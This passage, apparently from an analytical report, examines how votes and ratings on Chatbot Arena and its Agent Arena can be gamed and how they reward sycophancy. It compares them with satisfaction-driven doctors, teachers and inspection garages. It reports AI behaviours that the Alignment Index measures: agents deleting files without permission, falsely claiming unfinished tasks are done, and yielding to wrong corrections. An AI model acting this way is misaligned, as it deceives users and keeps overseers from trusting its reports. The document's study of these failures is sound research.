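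Arena's other practices affected rankings too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and almost 90% of the open ones.

Retiring a model can distort the scores of those that remain. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% of the time on another. Early battles mostly used the first type and later ones the second. When D was retired halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, so it ranked higher than it should have. This can happen without any provider being dishonest, but a provider with many models on the site has a better chance of keeping up with what voters ask.

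Arena disputes that it favours large companies. It says any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for, that it published its testing policy in March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Even if all this is true, applying the same rules to everyone favours companies that can afford to build 27 versions of a model.

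### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an experimental chat version had scored 1417 on Arena, as the software developer and blogger Willison recorded at the time. The score placed it second, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But the version that people could download was different. Meta acknowledged in its fine print that the tested version was "optimized for conversationality", according to press coverage quoted by Tsai (2025) in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

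Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was a custom one tuned for human preference. It also promised to tighten its rules and test the public version.

A few days later the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). According to the article, scores on the leaderboard were often very close and some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic, so a drop of 30 places may overstate the difference in quality. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher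 like me what to do* reports.

The episode shows that a provider can tune a model for votes and gain many places in the rankings. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because tuning for conversation may make a model funnier, chattier or easier to follow as well as more flattering, and it's impossible to tell from the rankings alone which of these effects won votes. The two versions may also have differed in other ways.

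Meta also behaved differently from the large hotel owners, which had the most to lose from fake reviews and apparently posted fewer of them. This may be because Meta didn't think it was breaking a rule. Arena itself said the problem was that Meta had interpreted its policy differently. Fear for its reputation may keep a company from committing outright fraud but do little to discourage practices that the platform seems to permit.

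### Arena's rules and its business

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its April 2026 policy still lets providers test several unreleased versions anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw a version. But if a provider later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. This should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score, though the policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough. In its 2025 reply, Arena had proposed 2,000, and only for providers that tested more than ten versions at once.

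The policy also deals with the Maverick problem. A provider that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the public one. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues recommended. It has not adopted their two strictest proposals, a limit of about three private versions per provider and a ban on withholding scores.

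Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, enough for outsiders to test how it turns votes into scores. But they can't calculate how much a particular model gained from selection, because they can't see the provider's unpublished scores.

Arena has a financial interest in how strict the rules are. The providers it ranks are also the customers of its $100-million-a-year evaluation business, and some of them would probably dislike a rule that made them publish every disappointing score. There is no evidence that a provider has bought a better ranking, and Arena would lose much of its value to customers if they stopped trusting its scores.

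Arena's router, Max, adds to the conflict because Arena now both judges models and sends them traffic. If outside developers adopt its routing service, a higher score will bring providers paid traffic as well as publicity, making gaming more profitable. But a router that sends people to overrated models will lose customers, so Arena also has a stronger reason to catch gaming that its users would notice.

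### Which kinds of gaming need sycophancy

Most of the methods described here would work just as well for a rude model as for a flattering one. They also have different remedies.

| Method | Does it reward flattery? | What would remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews or votes | No | Detecting and removing the fake raters |
| Publishing the luckiest of several identical versions | No | New votes after release |
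| Training on the questions Arena's visitors ask | Not necessarily | Testing on unfamiliar questions |
| Testing one version and releasing another | Only if the tested version flatters | Testing the public version |
| Tuning a model to please voters, or releasing the version they like best | Yes, where voters can't check the answers | Checking the answers for accuracy |

Gaming ratings can reduce accuracy even when it doesn't involve sycophancy. A provider that can buy a high rating has less reason to earn one, and a router that relies on the rating will send users to a worse model. But the damage tends to be temporary. The Amazon ratings fell once sellers stopped buying reviews, and an Arena score that is too high by luck tends to fall back towards the model's true level.

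Flattery is harder to remove because the votes for it are genuine. Suppose a provider tests two versions of a model on questions like the investor's, and releases the flattering one because it wins 53% of head-to-head votes. Arena's filter does not flag the voters, the public version matches the tested one, and thousands of new votes confirm its lead. Adjusting scores for style might remove some of the advantage, but the investor would still have the wrong answer.

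## What happens in professions paid or ranked by client satisfaction

Ratings can reward bad work even when the approval is genuine, but votes on AI answers rarely come with a record of what happened to the user afterwards. Medicine, university teaching and vehicle inspection do have such records. Researchers have used them to study how death rates vary with patient satisfaction, how grades in later courses vary with students' ratings of professors, and how the share of cars that garages pass varies with competition for customers.

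| Profession | What the client can judge | When the client judges it | Who bears the cost of poor work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The doctor's manner and explanations, and whether the doctor agreed to a request | Up to a year after a visit | Mostly the patient, and whoever pays the bills |
| University teaching | Clarity, workload and preparation for the course's own exam | Usually in the last weeks of the course | The student, in later courses and at work |
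| Vehicle inspection | Whether the car passed | Immediately | Everyone who breathes the exhaust |

An AI user who clicks thumbs up right after reading an answer has had less time to find mistakes than the patients or the students had.

### Satisfied patients and their health

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) studied 51,946 American adults who had visited a doctor or clinic in the previous year. Participants reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The study compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of health care.

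In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, and their care cost 8.8% more. They made slightly fewer emergency visits, though that difference could be due to chance. Among the 36,428 participants whose survival was tracked, for an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (confidence interval 5% to 53%).

Fenton and colleagues suggest that some patients ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good. Doctors often agree, which pleases the patients but exposes them to side effects and unnecessary procedures. The researchers cite earlier work in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to provide such services, including advanced scans for new back pain. This is the medical evidence most relevant to routing, because it concerns what professionals do when approval brings them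 income.

Very ill people may depend more on their doctors and feel more grateful to them. If this explained the difference in the risk of death, leaving out patients who had at least three chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor should have shrunk it, but it grew from 26% to 44%. Still, 9% more spending on care seems unlikely to raise the risk of death by 26%, so differences in health that the survey missed probably explain some of the gap.

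Other studies found that satisfied patients did better. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* describes research in which patients who were happier with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores cost Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, $2,698 less per patient over 30 days. Much of the saving came from fewer readmissions and less care after discharge.

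The surgical comparison is closer to what a router does because it ranks hospitals by their patients' average satisfaction, much as a router ranks models by their users' ratings. Fenton and colleagues compared patients, so their results don't show that highly rated doctors have more patients die. A patient may be both easily pleased and inclined to accept treatment, whoever the doctor is. Funding could also explain the hospital results, since a well-funded hospital might have both friendlier nurses and better surgeons.

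Both sets of results could be right, because satisfaction scores reward both helpful and needless care. Patients are pleased when a nurse explains how to care for a wound, which prevents an infection, and also when a doctor agrees to a needless scan, which may lead to a needless operation.

Fenton and colleagues note that doctors can refuse a request and still satisfy the patient by taking the patient's concerns seriously, but this requires longer visits. A chatbot has an advantage over a doctor here because it doesn't keep other patients waiting, so it can spend 20 minutes explaining why someone doesn't need antibiotics. But a doctor who gives in too often may face a patient with complications, a colleague's criticism or a lawsuit, while an AI provider may never learn what happened to the user.

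### Professors and later exams

University teaching offers stronger evidence because some universities assign students to professors at random. Random assignment prevents the best students from choosing the best professors and making those professors look more effective than they are.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy from 2000 to 2007. The academy randomly assigned students to sections of about 20 for compulsory courses. In introductory calculus, all sections had the same syllabus and exams. The same professor marked a given exam question for every student, so a lenient professor couldn't raise only their own students' scores. All students then had to take further courses that relied on calculus, including engineering, whatever their major.

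Carrell and West measured each calculus professor's effect on scores in the calculus course and in later courses. Professors whose students did well in calculus tended to have students who did worse afterwards. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.68, but the underlying estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship. At the very least, students' calculus scores were a poor guide to how a professor's students would do later.

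Student ratings tended to favour professors who raised scores in the calculus course over those who raised scores in later courses. Professors' rank in student ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with their rank for calculus scores and −0.31 with their rank for later scores. The professor who ranked last for later scores ranked sixth in student ratings. Senior professors tended to raise calculus scores less than lecturers did, but later scores more.

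Carrell and West can only guess at the reason. Professors saw the exam in advance, so less experienced ones may have taught closely to it, while more experienced ones taught the ideas behind it. The differences were modest for any one student. A professor one standard deviation better at raising calculus scores raised them by about 0.6% of the marks.

*Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found the same pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where most graduates enter the ordinary job market. The university randomly assigned students who entered in 1998 to classes for each compulsory course. They filled in anonymous questionnaires near the end of term, before the exam.

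In their 2011 working paper, Braga and colleagues estimate that having the best rather than the worst teacher in a course raised students' later grades by about 23% of a standard deviation, worth roughly €160 to €200 a year in starting pay. Yet students rated a teacher who was one standard deviation better at improving later grades about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move an average teacher down to the 31st percentile. Ratings rose with grades in the teacher's own course. Some of that could reflect easy marking, since teachers at Bocconi usually graded their own students.

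Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. Braga and colleagues take this as evidence that students rate how they feel about a course as well as what they learn from it. In their model, a teacher spends a share μ of the course on real teaching and the rest on drilling students for the exam. A student's grade and satisfaction are

grade = μ·h(e) + (1 − μ)·x

satisfaction = grade − e²/(2η)

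where e is the student's effort, h(e) is the grade that effort earns under real teaching, x is the grade that drilling gives everyone, and η is the student's ability. Effort is less unpleasant for abler students.

This can punish good teaching. Suppose that h(e) is the square root of effort and that drilling gives everyone a grade of 0.9. A student with η = 2 who gets only real teaching chooses an effort of 1 and earns a grade of 1.0. Subtracting 0.25 for the effort leaves satisfaction at 0.75, so the student prefers drilling despite the lower grade. A student with η = 16 chooses an effort of 4, earns a grade of 2.0 and ends with satisfaction of 1.5, so this student prefers real teaching. The results from Bocconi fit this account, because ratings agreed better with teachers' effectiveness in classes with more high-ability students.

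An AI tutor faces the same choice. It can have a learner attempt a problem, or it can supply a solution that the learner copies and forgets. Supplying the solution may earn more thumbs-up, even if the solution is entirely correct. The parallel doesn't apply to someone who only wants a finished spreadsheet. AI users can also leave, whereas these students had to stay with their teacher for a term and then take courses that tested what they had learned. Someone who uses a chatbot to avoid learning statistics may never be tested on it.

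### Do students learn more from popular professors?

Older research seemed to support student ratings. *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (Cohen, 1981) combined results from 68 courses in which several instructors taught different groups of students. The average correlation between an instructor's rating and the group's achievement was 0.43. Universities and handbooks for new lecturers relied on this finding for decades.

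Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found that Cohen's analysis of student ratings and learning had given a course with five groups the same weight as one with dozens. With only five groups, luck can easily produce a very high or very low correlation, and journals are more likely to publish strong correlations. A correlation across five groups has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, compared with about 0.36 for 30 groups. When Uttl and colleagues used only the courses in Cohen's data with at least 30 groups, the correlation between ratings and learning fell to 0.27.

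They then collected a larger set of studies. The average correlation between ratings and learning was 0.16 or 0.23, depending on the statistical method, before any correction for missing small studies. They concluded that ratings and learning have no significant correlation. The largest study covered 190 groups and found a correlation of 0.04.

These results don't contradict the ones from the Air Force Academy and Bocconi, because the older studies mostly measured learning by a final exam in the same course. Ratings could weakly predict scores on that exam and still mislead about how students would do in later courses. A router that checked ratings against benchmark scores could make a similar mistake if the benchmark tested only whether an answer looked right at the time.

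Cohen also found that ratings agreed better with achievement when students already knew their final grades. Knowing their grades may have helped students judge their teachers, or students may have rewarded teachers who gave them good grades. The first explanation supports asking AI users for ratings after they have seen how the advice worked out. The second suggests that even then, users may blame an accurate model for bad news.

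### Garages competing to pass cars

In vehicle inspection, clients choose between competing businesses and know whether their car passed. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages can't compete on the price of a test, passing customers' cars is one way they can attract business.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 sites from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same site the next year. Most testing sites also repair cars, so losing these customers could be expensive. Servicing and repairing one common model cost its owner over $2,200 a year, and about half of that would typically be the garage's gross margin.

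For each site, the researchers counted rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. After they adjusted for the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage, each extra rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, that increase means about one in 80 of the cars that would have failed passed instead.

Competition isn't random, so Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have proved that it caused the leniency. Busy areas might have better-maintained cars, for example, or mechanics who share tricks. But several comparisons point to competition for customers:

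- Pass rates did not rise with nearby rivals at sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose.
- Each extra rival raised pass rates by about 0.25 points for cars built before 2001, but had almost no effect for newer ones. A garage can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes, and the rules made this much easier with older cars.
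- Sites in their first year of business responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers, and about 40% of them closed within a year.
- Rivals had almost no effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no site had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is only about 2% of all failures. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Close rivals may therefore explain only a small part of the cheating, though drivers can also travel farther to find a lenient garage. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

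Competition can also discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* summarises a study that found firms had stronger incentives to behave well when they faced competition. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only when they faced competitive pressure. Competition may affect garages differently because they cheat on behalf of drivers, who therefore have a reason to stay, whereas customers who are cheated have a reason to leave.

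Credit ratings are another case in which the client wants a favourable verdict. Bond issuers pay agencies for their ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite research finding that ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market.

### How closely do AI providers resemble garages?

If a router allotted traffic only by ratings, AI providers would be in much the same position as the garages because they couldn't compete on price. They would also lose customers more easily, since a driver has to find another garage after a failed test, while a router can move thousands of requests from a poorly rated model to a better-rated one without users doing anything.

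The results for new garages suggest that new AI providers would be especially tempted to please users, because early ratings decide whether they get enough traffic to survive. An established company whose subscribers rarely switch would have less to gain, as with luxury cars. Competition made little difference for newer cars, where cheating was hard, so it should do less harm to answers that users or auditors can easily check, such as working code.

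Drivers and chatbot users differ mainly in what they want. Nearly every driver wants their car to pass, whether or not it should, while someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in their neck usually wants to know if it is dangerous. They may hope for reassurance, but false reassurance could kill them. The garage evidence therefore probably overstates the pressure on providers to give wrong medical advice.

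The comparison fits better when the user wants an AI's approval to show to someone else. A student might ask a model to confirm that an essay is entirely their own work, or a company might ask it to certify that a factory is safe. A model that confirms such claims too readily helps those users and harms anyone who relies on its answer. AI providers also have no equivalent of New York's audits for most of their models' answers.

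### When satisfaction and results diverge

A small calculation can bring the three professions together. Suppose a professional changes how they work. Let g be the immediate effect on the client's satisfaction, h the later effect on the client and x the effect on other people. If p is the detectability of the later effect, then

average change in rating = g + p·h

total change in benefit = g + h + x

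Ratings encourage bad work when the first line is positive and the second is negative, and discourage good work when the signs are reversed. The numbers below are made up.

| Change | g | h | x | Average change in rating | Total change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse explains wound care clearly | +2 | +5 | 0 | 2 + 5p | +7 |
| A professor teaches the ideas behind the exam | −2 | +5 | 0 | −2 + 5p | +3 |
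| A garage passes a polluting car | +5 | 0 | −20 | +5 | −15 |

The nurse's rating rises even if the patient never learns that the wound might have become infected. The professor's rating rises only if p is above 0.4, so asking students a year later might reverse the result. The garage's rating rises at any value of p, because the driver already knows what happened and doesn't bear the cost.

Satisfaction and results diverge when pleasing the client conflicts with doing good work, and either the client can't see the consequences before rating or other people bear them. Collecting ratings later and making answers easier to check can help only with consequences that fall on the client. An investor who acts on a model's false claim that they have broken even may discover the loss and rate the model lower next time. But a landlord who is wrongly told by a model that they can keep a tenant's deposit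 may be just as satisfied a year later, because the tenant lost the money.

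## What wins votes between AI answers

Researchers have the text of both answers for a very large number of votes comparing two AI models, so they can work out which features tend to help an answer win.

### Length and formatting

In August 2024 the group that ran Chatbot Arena wanted to know why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether length and formatting explained it by adding a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

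P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri − G·z)/400))

Here z measures how much longer model i's answer is than model j's, and G is the number of points one unit of z is worth. The software estimates G from the votes, as Arena later did for the effects of position and shared organisation. If long answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, G accounts for that advantage, and the scores of models that write long answers fall.

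To calculate z, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, then rescaled the result. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Lists, headings and bold text each had a similar term. The table converts the published coefficients into Arena points.

| Feature | Effect when the formula includes length and formatting | Effect when it includes only formatting |
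|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 points | – |
| Lists | 5 points | 19 points |
| Headings | 4 points | 8 points |
| Bold text | 3 points | 10 points |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equal rival's would win 56% of the votes. That advantage equals 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and 22nd place in November 2026.

Lists seem much less important once the formula includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from length. Some of the appeal of length may likewise come from accuracy. A model that works through a problem step by step writes more and may also be right more often, and LMSYS gives this as an example of what the regression can't separate. If the formula could include correctness, the 43 points might shrink too. Adjusting for length may therefore penalise some models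 for being thorough.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from sixth to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth. The leader, a version of ChatGPT-4o, stayed first.

On the site's hard prompts, adjusting for style moved GPT-4o mini from fourth to 11th, two places further than on all prompts. Changes in rank depend partly on how close the scores are, so the larger drop doesn't prove that style matters more for hard prompts. But nothing here suggests that style stops mattering to people who ask difficult questions.

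### Emojis and tone

In 2025 Arena extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. An AI model sorted chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

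A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, but some of that lead may come from differences in quality between cheerful models and plainer ones. A positive tone still had a strong effect in Arena's regression, which accounts for each model's overall strength. When Arena adjusted for formatting, emojis and tone, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose noticeably. So some of Maverick's success in April 2025 probably came from its style.

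These are still correlations. A chatbot that has solved a problem may sound cheerful, while one that has failed may apologise, so the quality of the answer could explain both the tone and the vote. Only an experiment that changed the tone and kept the content the same could separate the effect of tone from that of quality.

Tone is also different from sycophancy. Arena told the model that classified tone to ignore the user's messages, so the labels can't show whether a reply agreed with the user. If a user who is down 25% believes they have broken even, "Great question! You're actually down 25%" is cheerful and correct, while "Yes, you have broken even" is neutral and sycophantic. Arena's adjustment would take points from the first reply and give them to the second. To detect sycophancy, researchers need to know what the user believed and whether it was true.

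### How much of the gain is intelligence?

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to separate the appeal of a model's intelligence from the appeal of its style. Caoui, an economist, adapted a standard method for estimating what consumers value in competing products. In simplified form, the value a voter gets from an answer to a prompt q is

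u = b(q)·x + e

where x lists features such as the model's benchmark scores and the answer's tone, readability and formatting. The weights b(q) are how much the voter cares about each feature for that kind of prompt, and e is chance. The voter picks the answer with the higher u. The weights need to vary by prompt because someone who asks for a concise computer script wants a different kind of answer from someone who asks for a detailed plan for a trip to Paris.

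Caoui then calculated the value of whole models for a mix of prompts like those people send to ChatGPT. Between July 2024 and July 2025, improvements in the available models raised the average user's benefit by 38% if users pick the best model for every prompt, as an ideal preference router would do for them. If each user sticks with one company, the rise is 54%. Based on a survey estimate that these models were worth $98 a month to the average American user in 2024, the gains are worth about $37 and $53 a month.

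Intelligence, which Caoui measures by benchmark performance, reasoning ability and how much text a model can take in at once, accounted for 61% of the average user's gain. The share was 68% for mathematics and 71% for coding. Tone, readability, formatting and similar attributes accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain in practical guidance. This fits the theory that style counts for more when users can't easily check an answer. But readability also helps make practical advice useful, so a larger share for style doesn't by itself mean users were misled.

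For every type of prompt, voters favored answers from models that scored high on knowledge benchmarks. This is good evidence that votes reward ability and not only charm. Voters also liked positive answers and strongly disliked tentative ones, which is more troubling, because sometimes the honest answer is that nobody knows. Caoui found that answers from OpenAI and Google had become more assertive over time, while Anthropic's had changed little. Selection by votes could explain that trend, but so could improvements in the models that justify more confident answers.

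The study is a preliminary draft. Its measure of intelligence applies to the model rather than to each answer, and a model with excellent benchmark scores can still win a vote with a wrong answer. The estimates of benefit also assume that voters choose the answer that benefits them more. If the investor votes for the false reassurance that they have broken even, the calculation counts that reassurance as a gain to the investor.

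### Do voters prefer wrong answers?

No one seems to have published how often Arena's voters choose the less accurate of two answers. The closest evidence is an audit that Arena released in July 2026, covering more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. Its software split each answer into factual claims, and AI agents searched the web to estimate the probability that each was true.

In ordinary text battles, 87% of the claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were spread at random, about half of five-claim answers would include at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

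Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. If the correlation were 0.2, for example, and both scores followed bell curves, the better liked of two randomly chosen models would be the more factual one about 56% of the time.

If voters generally preferred errors, the correlation would be negative rather than weakly positive. Arena suggests two reasons why the correlation is weak. A model that declines to give any information makes no false claims but reasonably loses votes. A long answer full of facts can introduce more errors and still win because it looks thorough, and the voter may not notice the errors.

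As Arena gave factuality more weight, scores for OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed flat, while those for Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed flat. Scores for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Preference scores had climbed over time for nearly every provider, but only OpenAI had also steadily improved its factuality. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. A provider's newer models can therefore win more votes without being more accurate.

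Visitors can now switch on a ranking that combines both measures. The software finds the scores that minimise

(1 − w) × misfit with votes + w × misfit with fact checks

with w normally set to 25%. Arena says that unfactual models are then essentially unable to reach the top, and neither are models that avoid errors by being unhelpful. The ordinary ranking remained the default when Arena introduced this one.

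The fact checks can still miss sycophancy. If one answer makes true claims and the other makes no checkable claims, Arena scores the pair as a tie to avoid penalizing models for holding back. A reply that praises a patient's plan to stop taking a medicine, without stating any facts, would tie with one that correctly lists the dangers. The checks also average the truth of each answer's claims before comparing them, so an answer with one dangerous error can still score well if its other nine claims are trivial but true.

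### What Agent Arena measures

An AI agent uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to complete a task over many steps. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which scores the models behind such agents without pairwise votes. A user gives a job to a single agent, and Arena randomly selects the model that runs it. It started with five signals:

- Confirmed success is whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval.
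- Praise versus complaint compares the number of messages that praise the agent's work with the number that complain about it.
- Steerability is whether the agent acts successfully on the user's corrections.
- Bash recovery is how quickly the agent gets back to a working command after its own mistake on the command line.
- Tool hallucination is whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

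For each signal, a model's score is the average result in its sessions minus the average across models. At launch, Arena ranked GPT-5.5 first, at 10.7% above average, and Grok 4.3 last, at 25.1% below. By mid-August, the ranking covered 49 models and about 1.8 million sessions, according to Arena (2026).

Unlike the style adjustments, random selection ensures that differences between users or their jobs don't explain why one model gets more praise than another, except by chance. But the comparison doesn't show whether the model got more praise by doing better work or by describing its work more flatteringly.

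By November the headline index gave equal weight to four signals: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise versus complaint, steerability, and a revised bash measure. The first three depend on how users react, so three-quarters of the index still reflects some form of approval. This approval should be better informed than a quick vote, since users can open the finished document or run the program before they respond.

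Arena also found that agents that push back against users usually give in under further pressure, a pattern it calls "bluster". The steerability signal may reward giving in. According to an Arena help page (2026), a correction succeeds if the user accepts or builds on the agent's next response. If a user wrongly "corrects" an accurate spreadsheet and the agent gives in, the user will probably accept the result.

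### The steerability correction

Until September 2026, steerability measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out, so agents got no credit for avoiding mistakes.

Suppose two agents each receive 100 requests. The careless one gets 80 right immediately and fixes 16 of its 20 mistakes when the user objects. The careful one gets 96 right and fixes three of its four mistakes. The old measure would give the careless agent 80% and the careful one 75%, even though the careless agent made five times as many mistakes.

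Arena acknowledged that models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. On 30 September it began scoring every response it could judge, giving more weight to repeated corrections than to those the agent resolved at once. Without that extra weight, the careless agent would score 80% (96 good responses out of 120) and the careful one 95% (99 out of 104).

Twelve days later Arena fixed a similar fault in the bash signal. The old version covered only sessions in which a command had failed, so an agent got no credit when all its commands worked. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even if it had little to do with the original failure. The new version counts failures per command, and an AI judge decides which failures were the agent's fault.

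A router that relied on the old scores could have sent work to agents that made more mistakes, though neither fault involved flattery. In October, Arena also released a version of its Max router for agent tasks. Arena says this version matches the leading models in Agent Arena and costs 37% less than top models.

### The Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models over 90,000 real agent sessions and measures three kinds of failure. Unauthorised action means doing something the user didn't ask for or permit, such as deleting files. False attribution means attributing to the user something that the evidence contradicts. Deceptive completion means claiming that an unfinished task is done.

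Arena reports that alignment has improved across model generations, and that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), several OpenAI models ranked near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranked sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

Deceptive completion is the failure most like sycophancy, because users want to hear that the job is finished. Suppose an agent says it has checked every figure in a budget but has checked none. A user who believes it may click approve and write "perfect, thanks", which would raise the model's scores for task completion and praise. The false claim would also lower the model's score on the Alignment Index, but only if Arena detects it.

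The index doesn't cover every kind of sycophancy. For example, an agent can follow its instructions and finish the job by writing a polished plan for a hopeless business without mentioning that the business is hopeless.

Approval is an even worse guide when the user wants to harm someone else, because that user would approve of a model that helps. In December 2026 Arena published a preview of a safety ranking based on 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, including attempts at fraud and hacking. 凤凰网 reports that 15 open-weight models carried out the request in about 15% of test runs, with rates from 3.6% for the safest model to 44.2% for the least safe. Reading only the final reply could also mislead, because in 29.5% of cases a model had already taken some action before it refused.

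These tests often replace users with AI judges, which have biases too. In a study published in September, Arena found that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did.

### Where the rankings disagree

The table compares ranks on 22 November 2026 in two lists from Arena. The first is based on votes on chat answers (Arena, 2026), and the second, the *Coding Index* (2026), applies the agent signals to programming sessions.

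| Model and effort setting | Rank by chat votes | Rank on the Coding Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | Below 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 4 (preliminary) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | Below 15 | 8 |

Some of the differences arise because chatting and programming require different skills. The amount of work a model does also matters. Claude Fable 5.2 took about an hour and cost $33 on a typical coding task, while Gemini 4 Carbon took 17 minutes and cost about $2. In chat, Fable 5.2 scored 25 points lower than Carbon. Chat questions may rarely need that much work, or voters may not notice when it makes an answer more accurate.

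Fable 5.2 led the Coding Index by 107 points, but it came second on task completion, which is based on users' confirmations of success. Only 12 points separated the top three models on that measure, so the overall lead must come from the other signals. If users only click approve or disapprove, their ratings may therefore do little to help a router choose between the best coding agents.

OpenAI had no model in the top 15 by chat votes, but it had six in the top 15 on the Coding Index. Its models also ranked near the top of the Alignment Index in October and tended to rise in July when Arena gave factuality more weight. These results cover different dates, models and tasks, but they suggest that chat votes underweight reliability. They could also mean that people find OpenAI's answers less pleasant to read, which is a legitimate reason to prefer another model.

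The factuality audit is the fairest of these comparisons because it checks answers from the same battles people voted on. Even there, an inaccurate answer can win because it agrees with the user or because it is longer, more confident or better organised. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would have to ask a model the same question on behalf of users with opposite beliefs and see which replies those users prefer.

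## Whether people prefer sycophantic answers in controlled experiments

Researchers can isolate the effect of agreement by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ mainly in how readily they take the user's side. In most such experiments since 2025, people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but in one they slightly preferred the less sycophantic one. Much of the variation in results comes from the choice of comparison chatbot, which was critical of users in some experiments, neutral in some, and already agreeable in others.

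### Sycophancy against criticism

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

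The table shows how much higher participants rated the sycophantic replies on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +0.61 |

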